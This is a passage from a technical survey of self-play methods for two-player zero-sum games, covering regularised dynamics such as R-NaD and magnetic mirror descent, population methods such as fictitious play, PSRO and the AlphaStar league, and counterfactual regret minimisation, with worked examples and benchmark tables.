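| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.0201 | 2.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9975 | 0.88 |

The third row diverges despite its pull because its steps are too large for a pull that weak. Play converges exactly when $h<2t/(1+t^2)$, so a weaker pull requires smaller steps.

Older remedies do not need a reference policy. In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, compute the gradients there, and apply those gradients from the original point. In matching pennies, each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $1-h^2+h^4$, which is 0.9901 for a step size of $h=0.1$. Optimistic methods have a similar effect by extrapolating from the previous gradient. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) treats both as viable but uses a reference policy, citing that approach's record with neural networks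 in Stratego and the online strategy game Generals.io.

Matching pennies makes a uniform reference look better than it is, because the game's equilibrium happens to be uniform. A lopsided version gives player 1 a payoff of 0.25 if both show heads, 2.25 if both show tails, and −0.75 otherwise. The expected payoff is $(x-0.5)(y-0.5)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the players' biases (the probability of heads minus the probability of tails), and both biases are 0.5 at equilibrium. With a pull of 0.5 towards uniform play, the players instead converge to the equilibrium of a different game, the one that includes the pull. Their biases there are 0.2 and 0.6, and their exploitability in the game without the pull is 0.1.

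A weaker pull toward the reference would bring the players closer to the true equilibrium but require smaller steps. They can instead keep the pull at 0.5 and move the reference. If they take 0.2 and 0.6 as the new reference and learn again, they settle at 0.48 and 0.64. A third round ends at about 0.55 and 0.54. The distance from the true equilibrium falls from 0.71 at uniform play to 0.32, 0.14 and 0.06 after the three rounds, and each further round multiplies it by 0.45.

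### Regularised Nash Dynamics

Perolat and colleagues proposed this scheme for general two-player zero-sum games in 2020 and called it Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) in their 2022 paper. Each round has three steps.

1. **Change the reward.** With a reference policy $\rho$ and a strength $\eta$, player $i$ receives

$$r_i(a)-\eta\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)}+\eta\log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})}$$

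A player loses reward when it chooses an action to which its policy gives a higher probability than the reference does, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. If $\eta=0.2$ and a player shows heads with probability 0.9 where the reference has 0.5, it loses 0.12 when it shows heads and gains 0.32 when it shows tails.

2. **Solve the changed game.** The players learn by replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary game theory that raises the probability of an action in proportion to how far it beats the player's average. The changed game has a single equilibrium, and the distance to it, measured by a suitable function, shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least $\eta$.

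3. **Reset the reference.** The solution becomes the next round's reference policy.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, starting from a reference in which both players show heads with probability 0.999. With $\eta=0.2$, one player shows heads with probability 0.896 after the first round and the other with probability 0.263. Solving the same equations for a second round gives 0.47 and 0.39, both closer to the equilibrium value of one half.

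The proof of convergence uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, which is zero only when two policies agree. Each round lowers the divergence between the Nash equilibrium and the current policy by at least the divergence between the new solution and the old reference. The sequence can therefore stop changing only at an equilibrium of the original game. A larger $\eta$ makes each round faster and more stable, but it keeps the solutions closer to the reference, so more rounds are needed. The theorem assumes that the players solve every round exactly, in continuous time.

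### DeepNash at Stratego

In 2022 DeepMind's program DeepNash applied R-NaD to Stratego. Each player sets up 40 pieces in secret, and there are about $10^{66}$ possible arrangements. The game tree has around $10^{535}$ nodes, compared with $10^{360}$ for Go. The methods that had worked in poker split the game into small parts and searched them, but Perolat and colleagues considered Stratego too large for that. DeepNash used no search and learned both the set-up and the moves by self-play. It used a neural network instead of a table, and took a fixed number of learning steps instead of computing an exact solution.

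In April 2022 DeepNash played 50 ranked Stratego matches against strong human players on the online platform Gravon and won 42 of them. That put it third in the platform's 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs. In one match it used a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase a strong piece. The opponent apparently took the Scout for the highest-ranked piece, sent a Spy to capture it, and lost the Spy.

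DeepNash needed fixes that the theory does not cover. Its neural network gives every legal action some positive probability, so it occasionally made obvious blunders. The team trimmed very unlikely actions during late training and filtered out remaining mistakes during play. DeepNash's win rates also do not measure its exploitability, and it is no longer the strongest Stratego program. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes a later program, Ataraxos, as superhuman.

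### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, put the pull into the policy update instead of the reward. They call the reference a magnet and the method magnetic mirror descent. Its update is

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[q_t(a)\big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\Big\}$$

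The first term is the expected value of the next policy, where $q_t(a)$ is the value of action $a$ against the opponent's current policy. The second is the pull towards the reference $\rho$, with strength $\alpha$. The third penalises large changes from the current policy $\pi_t$, so a small step size $\eta$ keeps the next policy nearby. With a finite set of actions the solution has a closed form:

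$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ \big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

Suppose a player has two actions of equal value, plays them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and has a uniform reference policy. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\eta=0.1$, one update changes the probabilities to 0.89 and 0.11. Without the reference policy, they would not change.

If the reference stays fixed and uniform, the method converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{q(a)/\alpha}$. Better actions are more likely, but no action has probability zero. The guarantee requires $\eta\le\alpha/L^2$, where $L$ bounds how fast the payoff slopes change (at most the largest payoff, in the norm used for the guarantee). This is the condition from matching pennies, but about twice as strict when the pull is weak. Each step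 then multiplies the bound on the divergence from the solution by $1/(1+\eta\alpha)$. With $L=1$, $\alpha=0.1$ and the largest permitted $\eta$, the bound halves every 70 steps. With $\alpha=0.01$ it halves only every 6,900 steps, so a weak fixed pull is a slow way to get near a Nash equilibrium.

R-NaD provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, while magnetic mirror descent with a fixed reference policy reaches only a quantal response equilibrium, so its exploitability stays above zero (Holeček and Lisý, 2026, *NashDreamer*). The remaining exploitability depends on the reference. Kubicek and colleagues prove that if the reference has exploitability $\epsilon$, the solution's total divergence from it is at most $\epsilon$ divided by the regularization strength. Regularizing towards a nearly optimal policy therefore adds little exploitability.

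These guarantees also depend on how the players represent their policies. The proof by Sokota and colleagues covers policies over complete plans for the game, and an equivalent representation called sequence form. A neural network instead gives action probabilities for each situation separately. Sokota and colleagues observed convergence in that case too, but did not prove it. Kubicek and colleagues report that a recent result extends the guarantees to it.

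To reach a Nash equilibrium, Sokota and colleagues either weakened the pull towards the reference policy over time or let the reference trail behind the current policy. On small benchmark games, both variants matched or beat counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard regret-based method for poker, though its refinement CFR+ performed best. In Leduc poker, a simplified game with a few cards, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while the 2020 version of R-NaD needed 200,000.

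### What the reference should be

Weakening the pull requires a schedule, and a schedule that suits one game may fail in another. Much recent work therefore keeps the pull constant and moves the reference. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this works for magnetic mirror descent if the players solve each round fully and use the solution as the next reference. The proof assumes that the game has a Nash equilibrium that gives each action a positive probability. Every round then brings play strictly closer to any such equilibrium, and the sequence converges to an equilibrium.

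The practical algorithm, NashPG, uses the last round's policy as the reference and runs PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, with the KL penalty added. It needs about 20 more lines of code than ordinary PPO self-play. It has no convergence guarantee, because it cuts each round short and weights situations by how often current play reaches them. It never diverged in tests on seven games. In the three games too large to compute exploitability exactly, it beat R-NaD by 0.10 to 0.16 per game on average. Against magnetic mirror descent, it won clearly only in heads-up no-limit poker, by 0.111. Its margins of 0.008 in Liar's Dice and 0.004 in Battleship were within the noise.

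Yu and colleagues also tested why R-NaD had lagged. They kept its changed reward and its resets but replaced its learning rule, an approximation of replicator dynamics, with PPO. The switch sometimes hurt performance in the smallest games, but it closed most of the gap to NashPG in larger ones. The changed reward and resets therefore seem sound, and R-NaD's weakness in large games comes mostly from its learning rule.

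A uniform reference also gives probability to dominated actions, which earn less than some other action whatever the opponent does. No Nash equilibrium uses these actions, but in games with many of them, their combined probability can be large. For example, in a quantal response equilibrium with $\alpha=1$ and three equally good actions, a single bad action worth 2 points less receives 4% of the probability, but 97 such actions receive 81% between them. Lowering $\alpha$ reduces this share, but it also weakens the pull toward the reference that stops the circling.

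*EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) replaces the uniform reference with a network whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters. After each update, the reference parameters move a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the current ones. As the policy's probability of playing a bad action falls, the reference's gradually falls too, while the pull towards the reference stays equally strong. Averaging parameters does not average policies exactly, but the reference only has to be a useful anchor.

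To test the idea, the researchers added a forfeit action to small games. Forfeiting was always worse than any normal outcome. In a harder variant, the player had to steer across a grid to the square for its chosen action and forfeited if it missed, so almost every sequence of moves was bad. The table gives the average exploitability over 24 runs. The uniform references weakened over time, on either a linear or a power-law schedule.

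| Game | Uniform, linear | Uniform, power law | EMAgnet, final policy | EMAgnet, reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| The same, with forfeit | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| The same, with grid | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel with four cards | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| The same, with grid | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |

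The methods did not differ significantly in plain biased rock-paper-scissors, but EMAgnet did better when a forfeit action was the only change, which supports the explanation about dominated actions. The gain is only relative to the other methods, since an exploitability of 0.179 in a version of rock-paper-scissors is still far from equilibrium. The underlying games are also all small.

A moving reference can also lag too far behind the learner, pulling it back towards play that the opponent has since learned to beat. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, compares a running average with periodic snapshots like those of R-NaD. A snapshot held for 200 updates is between 0 and 199 updates old, about 100 on average. A running average that moves 1% of the way towards the current policy at each update has a constant lag of about 100. Savcı finds that the learner collapses when the maximum lag is too large,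 and proves that among weighted averages of past policies with the same mean lag, the maximum is smallest when the lag is constant.

Savcı compared the two methods at that setting on a zero-sum version of the Coin Game, a small grid game, and counted a run as collapsed if a newly trained opponent earned a positive return against the final policy. The running average collapsed in none of 40 runs and the snapshot in 10 of 40. No runs collapsed when snapshots were held for 100 updates, but 75% collapsed with a slower running average. Over all settings the two methods failed about equally often (25% and 32%, with overlapping error margins), and after tuning they performed equally well. The running average is therefore easier to set up, but it does not perform better. Savcı proves convergence only from starting points near an equilibrium. On larger matrix games, a strong pull towards the average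 made the learner stop early, at an exploitability of about 0.1.

Savcı also trained PPO without search on board games in which both players see everything. After ordinary self-play, a new challenger beat the policy in 79% of games at Connect Four and 94% at Othello. Pulling the policy toward a moving reference cut these figures to 43% and 55%. The argument that self-play suffices in such games therefore does not cover every learner. Policy gradients change a network's replies in all positions at once, and nothing makes the network settle the end of the game before the opening. In Animal Shogi, a chess-like game on a board of twelve squares, ordinary self-play improved steadily. A challenger won 25% of games against the resulting policy and 43% against one trained with a running average, and the ordinary policy also won when the two played each other. This suggests that the pull toward a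 reference weakens the policy when play does not cycle.

### Which equilibrium the players reach

Many zero-sum games have a range of equilibria. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the first player may bluff with the lowest card with any probability from 0 to 1/3, and that probability determines the rest of the equilibrium. All these equilibria earn the same amount against a perfect opponent but different amounts against opponents who make mistakes.

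In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) found in six small games that the equilibrium self-play reaches depends on the algorithm and hardly on the random seed. Regularised methods with a uniform reference reach the most random (highest-entropy) equilibrium, whereas methods that average over time to reduce regret do not. Leal conjectures that regularised methods reach the equilibrium closest to their reference in KL divergence. The finding for uniform references would then be a special case, because the highest-entropy equilibrium is the closest one to uniform play.

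If the conjecture holds, a designer can choose the equilibrium by choosing the reference. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested this on five small games by starting the reference at a chosen equilibrium and then resetting it as usual. The probability that identifies the equilibrium ended up 0.007 from its target on average, and the median NashConv was 0.00005. Leaving the reference fixed at a non-equilibrium policy also steered play, but raised NashConv to between 0.08 and 0.25.

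Steering partly failed on one game, where a request for 0.32 produced 0.186, a valid equilibrium but not the requested one. Step size also mattered. At the default setting, one game did not converge, and another came close to equilibrium in every run but reached different equilibria from run to run, a difference that would not show up in a single run. With a smaller step, both games consistently converged to the most random equilibrium.

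## How do populations of past policies lead to an equilibrium?

Regularised self-play stops the circling by keeping a single policy near a reference. Population methods instead keep past policies as training opponents. A learner that faces a mixture of all of them gains little from beating the latest one if it forgets how to beat the earlier ones. The oldest such method predates modern reinforcement learning.

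### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play around 1950 as a way to compute the solution of a zero-sum game. In each round, each player finds a best response to the average of everything its opponent has played so far, and then mixes that response into its own average:

$$\bar\pi_i^{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar\pi_i^{k}+\frac{1}{k+1}\,\mathrm{BR}\big(\bar\pi_{-i}^{k}\big)$$

Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both open with rock, and keep their current symbol whenever another would do equally well. They then play paper for three rounds, scissors for six, rock for nine, paper for twelve and so on. Their current play never settles, but each stretch is a smaller share of the history than the one before, so the average frequency of each symbol approaches one third. The exploitability of the averages is 0.083 after 109 rounds and 0.027 after 976. Cutting exploitability to a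 third therefore takes about nine times as many rounds, so it falls in proportion to $t^{-1/2}$.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategies in fictitious play approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Her argument implies a rate of only $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ for players with $m$ and $n$ actions, according to Wang's *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025). Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate is always $t^{-1/2}$. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted this in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but their example required every tie to be broken in the most harmful way. Wang constructed a game with ten actions per player that has no ties after the first step and converges no faster than $t^{-1/3}$. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026), Abernethy, Lazarsfeld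 and Wibisono constructed a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions and a rate of $t^{-1/k}$ for every whole number $k \geq 2$. At $k=4$ the game has 20 actions, and halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds. Karlin's rate does hold for some families of games, including a generalisation of rock-paper-scissors, according to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP), which makes fictitious play work in large games by approximating both the best responses and the average policies with neural networks. Each player trains one network by reinforcement learning to respond to the opponent's average play. It trains a second network to imitate its own past best responses, which approximates its average policy. In Leduc poker, NFSP came close to a Nash equilibrium,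 while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. In Limit Texas Hold'em, a full-size poker game, it approached the performance of superhuman programs that relied on expert knowledge.

*DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) extended the idea to continuous actions such as steering. Ordinary policy networks for such actions tend to concentrate around a single choice, which makes it hard for a player to mix between passing on the left and passing on the right. DiffFP uses a diffusion model as the best response because it can represent several separate choices. In racing and pursuit games, DiffFP converged up to three times faster than reinforcement learning baselines, and its success rate was 30 times higher on average.

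### Solving a game between policies

Fictitious play gives the earliest, weakest policies the same weight as the best ones. The double oracle algorithm (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) instead chooses the weights by solving a small game. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to large games as policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Each player starts with one policy, and every round has four steps.

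1. **Solve the meta-game.** The meta-game is a table whose rows and columns are the stored policies. Its solution gives each player a probability for each of its policies.
2. **Train a response.** The opponents' mixture stays fixed, so any single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm can look for the best response.
3. **Enlarge the population.** Each player stores its new policy.
4. **Fill in the table.** The program plays the new policies against the stored ones and records the average results.

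The solver used in step 1 determines which algorithm results. If it computes a Nash equilibrium, PSRO is double oracle with learned responses. If it weights all past policies equally, the result is fictitious play. If it puts all the weight on the newest policy, each learner responds only to the opponent's latest policy.

With exact best responses and a Nash solver, the procedure stops at an equilibrium of the full game. It stops when neither player's best response gains anything against the current mixtures, which means that no policy inside or outside the population can improve on them. It must eventually stop because each earlier round adds at least one new policy, and a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies. Learned responses weaken this guarantee because they may miss an improvement.

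Here is PSRO with a Nash solver on rock-paper-scissors, starting with only rock.

| Round | Population | Solution of the meta-game | Best response in the full game | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing gains | 0 |

If a population for rock-paper-scissors starts with rock and then adds paper, the equilibrium of the meta-game between those two policies is for both players to always play paper. Scissors beats paper just as reliably as paper beats rock, so adding paper does not reduce exploitability. The population reaches the full game's equilibrium only when it contains all three moves. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), describes a more extreme worst case, in which exploitability rises until the last round.

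A better mixture in round 2 was rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3, which loses at most 1/3 per game on average, whatever the opponent does. Solving the meta-game did not find this mixture because the table had no row for scissors. The population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the stored policies can reach. In this example it falls from 1 to 1/3 to 0.

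Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with NFSP in Leduc poker. PSRO improved faster at first, but NFSP ended with lower exploitability. They attribute NFSP's lower exploitability to how the two methods mix policies. A PSRO player draws one policy before the game and follows it to the end, while NFSP's second network learns a separate mixture for every situation, including those late in a hand. PSRO won more against weak fixed opponents. These results don't show whether either method beats a well-tuned policy gradient.

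They also measured how much independently trained agents depend on the opponent they trained with. In a laser tag game where each agent sees only part of the map, they paired agents from training runs that differed only in random seed. On a small map, these pairs earned an average reward 34% lower than agents trained together, and on the largest map it was 72% lower. A parallel version of PSRO with ten levels of policies cut these losses to 5.5% and 15%.

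### The AlphaStar league

The best-known system built on this idea is AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. The game's strategies beat one another in a cycle. For example, an early attack defeats a player who invests everything in the economy but fails against one who builds defences. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind, describes the program. AlphaStar began with networks that imitated human players, and then trained a league of agents by reinforcement learning. From time to time each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) explains which agents trained against which.

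The league was meant to produce three main agents, one for each of the game's races. They played against themselves and against every frozen player in the league. In plain self-play, an agent can forget how to beat a strategy once its opponent stops using it. The frozen players kept using such strategies, so the main agents kept training against them.

Main exploiters played only against the main agents, so they didn't have to be good against anyone else. They targeted the main agents' particular weaknesses, which an opponent rarely does when a policy always plays against itself.

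League exploiters played against all the frozen players and looked for strategies that worked against the league as a whole. This added strategies that frozen copies alone could not supply, since a league's members can only learn to beat strategies it already contains. Both kinds of exploiter could return to the human-imitating network after adding a copy to the league, so that the next search did not continue from one narrow strategy.

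In October 2019 AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top tier of the online ladder, with all three races, placing it above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the conditions as professionally approved and the game as unrestricted. The result depended on human game records and enormous computing power as well as the league, so it does not show how much the population contributed. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports an attempt to copy the league with five agents, using a system that generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30.

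### What a growing population costs

Every PSRO round contains a full reinforcement learning problem for each player. In a typical experiment on six-card Leduc poker, 100 rounds with 10,000 games per response add up to 2 million training games for the two players. Training can be stopped early to stay within a budget, but Karthikeyan and Pant point out that this leaves under-trained policies in the population.

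The payoff table grows with the square of the population. Two players with 100 policies each have 10,000 pairings, and adding one policy per player in the next round creates 201 more. Estimating each win rate from 1,000 games gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and takes 10 million games for the first 10,000 pairings. Three players with 100 policies each would have a million combinations, which is one reason games with many players need other methods. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) proposes to remove these simulated games.

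The number of rounds may also be exponential. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves this with a game in which both players secretly choose a number. The larger number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the largest allowed number. But the best response to an opponent who plays 500 is 501, so the largest number in the population rises by at most one per round.

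If the players spell out their numbers one binary digit at a time, a game with 20 digits contains about a million numbers but needs only a few dozen states to describe. Double oracle takes at least 350,000 rounds on average in this game when it starts from random policies. The best responses are unique, so a better tie-breaking rule would not help.

Zhang and Sandholm's lower bounds rest on stronger assumptions for games in which the players see everything, or whose positions form a tree as in poker. Their tree-shaped zero-sum example works only if the algorithm chooses the worst available equilibrium and the worst available best response every round, and it fails if the algorithm adds only responses that gain more than some fixed amount. They also note that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play, even in games too large to enumerate.

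Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, attribute slow progress to the solver's limited information. For any solver that uses only the payoff table of the stored policies, they construct a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every policy. Some of these games have equilibria that use only a few policies, and a solver with access to the whole game would finish in a few rounds. Changing how the solver weighs the stored policies therefore cannot by itself remove the worst case.

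### Choosing better additions

One group of remedies adds a diversity bonus, which rewards a new policy for differing from those already stored. Another replaces the meta-game's solution with the mixture that is hardest to exploit in the full game. Anytime PSRO finds that mixture by adjusting the weights on the stored policies while an opponent keeps learning to beat them. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it would replace pure paper in round 2 with the mixture of rock and paper that loses at most 1/3. This makes the final policy safer whenever training stops. However, the 2024 survey by Bighashdel and colleagues relays the objection that a steady decline in population exploitability does not show that anytime PSRO picks better additions, because population exploitability cannot rise when a population grows, whichever policies the method adds.

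Global PSRO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, compares several candidate policies before adding one to the population. In each iteration, it trains responses to the meta-game's solution and to a set of random mixtures. It estimates how exploitable the population would be with each response included, then adds the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent that the estimation produced. Training all the candidates separately would take far too much compute, so a single network represents them and takes the mixture as an input. NeuPL, an earlier method, shared a network in this way across the whole population.

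The table gives estimated population exploitability on 13-card Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. Each figure is a mean over four runs, and all methods had the same budget of environment steps.

| Method | After 38.4 million steps | After 76.8 million | After 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.369 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| PSRO, Nash solver | 0.411 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
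| PSRO, Nash solver, diversity bonus | 0.494 | 0.335 | 0.211 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL, Nash solver | 0.298 | 0.225 | 0.142 |
| Global PSRO | 0.160 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

Anytime PSRO started well but then barely improved, and it finished level with ordinary PSRO. The diversity bonus did not help with a Nash solver, but with equal weights it lowered the final figure from 0.230 to 0.149. Global PSRO ended at about a quarter of ordinary PSRO's figure, though the measure favors Global PSRO because the method selects policies by an estimate of the same quantity. Its lead over NeuPL suggests that the selection step matters more than the shared network. Global PSRO also lost most of its advantage when the researchers replaced the selection step with a random choice. In Kuhn poker, where a handful of policies nearly covers the game, ordinary PSRO did slightly better.

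Reusing games can also reduce the number needed for training. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) let all players learn their responses from one shared set of games, played with the current mixtures. This worked in Kuhn poker but stalled in Leduc poker, because the recorded games seldom reached the situations that a better response would lead to. Having each player use its partly trained response half of the time while collecting data brought the result close to that of ordinary PSRO, with half as many training games. Training a separate response every tenth round closed most of the remaining gap. Their theorem bounds the extra error by $2R\delta$, where $R$ is the range of payoffs and $\delta$ is the share of exploratory play. At the best setting, $\delta=0.5$, the bound equals the whole range of payoffs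 and guarantees nothing, so the evidence for that setting is experimental.

Other methods store the meta-game as a tree. A tree lets a player mix policies at every decision, so it can combine the opening of one policy with the endgame of another, which a table of whole policies cannot do. Two double oracle variants that use trees need a number of rounds only polynomial in the size of the game. However, the tree can grow exponentially if the method adds every new response at every decision point. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, control this growth by adding each response only at selected decision points.

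### Responses written as code

The policies in these populations are neural networks, which people can't easily read or check. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, carries out step 2 by writing each best response as a commented program. Its prompt contains the rules of the game and either the source code of the opponents in the current mixture or a summary of how they play. The system then tests the program against the mixture. In one version, the model receives the score and revises the program, up to ten times. In another, an evolutionary search called AlphaEvolve mutates many programs in parallel and favours those with high scores.

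The researchers ran 20 rounds on matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors and 100 hands of Leduc poker. They tested the final mixtures against 43 programs from past rock-paper-scissors competitions and against three poker players: one that plays a near-exact equilibrium, one that always calls and one that folds whenever it can. The table gives the average score per match and the loss to the most successful opponent. Where the researchers specify the input, the results are for versions that received summaries of the opponents.

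| Method | Rock-paper-scissors, average | Rock-paper-scissors, worst loss | Leduc, average | Leduc, worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Repeated revision | 99.3 | 31.6 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |

A stronger search for responses reduced the worst loss in both games. In poker, the evolutionary version also beat the equilibrium player's average of 39.8, because its programs detected opponents who always call and stopped bluffing against them. The code of one Leduc program estimates how often its opponent folds and uses that to calculate whether a raise is profitable. The best single rock-paper-scissors program runs 32 predictors and weights their votes by the fifth power of their recent success.

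PSRO with neural networks is a weak baseline here, because it lost heavily on average in rock-paper-scissors, where random play would have averaged about zero. The worst losses were measured against a short list of known opponents, so they are lower bounds on exploitability. The model may also have been trained on discussions of these competitions. When the prompt left out all information about the opponents, the programs still averaged 135.3 but lost 614.2 to their worst opponent, so the low losses depend on responding to the population. Hennes and colleagues have not tried the method on games the size of Stratego or StarCraft, where describing the state and the opponents in a prompt would be much harder.

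## How are games with hidden information solved?

Population methods improve a player by adding whole policies. The strongest poker programs instead run a small learner at every decision in the game, and most of them do more computation during play. Hidden information complicates both the learning and the computation during play because the best decision in one situation can depend on what the player would do in others.

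### What a bluff is worth

Suppose two players each put 1 into a pot. Player 1 receives an ace or a queen with equal probability, and player 2 always holds a king, as both players know. Player 1 can check, which ends the hand, or bet 1 more. After a bet, player 2 can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 1. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

With a queen, player 1 loses 1 by checking. Betting earns 1 if player 2 folds and loses 2 if player 2 calls. The result of the bet depends on what player 1 would have done with an ace, because that determines player 2's best reply. If player 1 would have checked an ace, a bet can only mean a queen, so player 2 calls and the bluff loses 2. If player 1 always bets an ace and rarely bluffs, player 2 folds and the bluff earns 1.

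At equilibrium, player 1 always bets an ace and bluffs with a queen one time in three, and player 2 calls a bet two times in three. A queen then loses 1 on average whether player 1 bets or checks, and player 2 loses 1 on average whether it calls or folds. Player 1 wins 1/3 per hand overall. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the value of a decision depends on what the players do next, what they did earlier, and what they would have done earlier with other information. In chess, it depends only on what they do next.

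### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in 2007, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR works with information sets, which are groups of situations that a player cannot tell apart. A player must therefore choose each action with the same probability in every situation in the set. In the small poker game, player 2 has one information set after a bet. It contains two situations, one where player 1 holds an ace and one where player 1 holds a queen.

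The program starts from uniform policies, plays both sides, and repeats three steps.

1. For every information set $I$ and action $a$, it computes the counterfactual value

$$v_i(I,a)=\sum_{h\in I}p_{-i}(h)\,u_i(h,a)$$

Here $p_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent bring about situation $h$, and $u_i(h,a)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff if it takes action $a$ in $h$ and both players then follow their current policies. The formula leaves out player $i$'s own probability of reaching $h$, so the player keeps learning about situations that its current policy avoids.

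2. It subtracts the value of the current policy in that information set from the value of each action. The difference is the action's regret for this iteration, and the program adds it to a running total $R(I,a)$.

3. It sets the next policy by regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to its total regret and ignores negative totals:

$$\pi(I,a)=\frac{\max(R(I,a),0)}{\sum_b\max(R(I,b),0)}$$

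If no total is positive, the next policy is uniform.

In the first iteration, player 2 calls half of all bets, so player 1 earns $-1/2$ on average by betting a queen and $-1$ by checking it. Chance deals the queen with probability 1/2, which makes the counterfactual values $-1/4$ and $-1/2$. The current policy mixes the two actions equally and is worth $-3/8$. The regrets are therefore 1/8 for betting and $-1/8$ for checking, so player 1 bets every queen in the second iteration. Player 2 now calls every bet, and the counterfactual values become $-1$ for betting and $-1/2$ for checking. This adds 0 to the regret for betting and 1/2 to the regret for checking. The totals become 1/8 and 3/8, so player 1 bluffs with probability 1/4 in the third iteration.

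| Iteration | Player 1 bluffs with a queen | Player 2 calls | Total regret for betting a queen, afterwards | Total regret for checking it, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −3/4 | 1/2 |

The bluffing rate fluctuates, but its average over the four iterations is 0.44, and with more iterations the average approaches the equilibrium rate of 1/3.

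### Why the average policy converges

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the player's positive regrets at the individual information sets. Regret matching shrinks the average regret at each set in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ iterations, so the average regret for the whole game also goes to zero.

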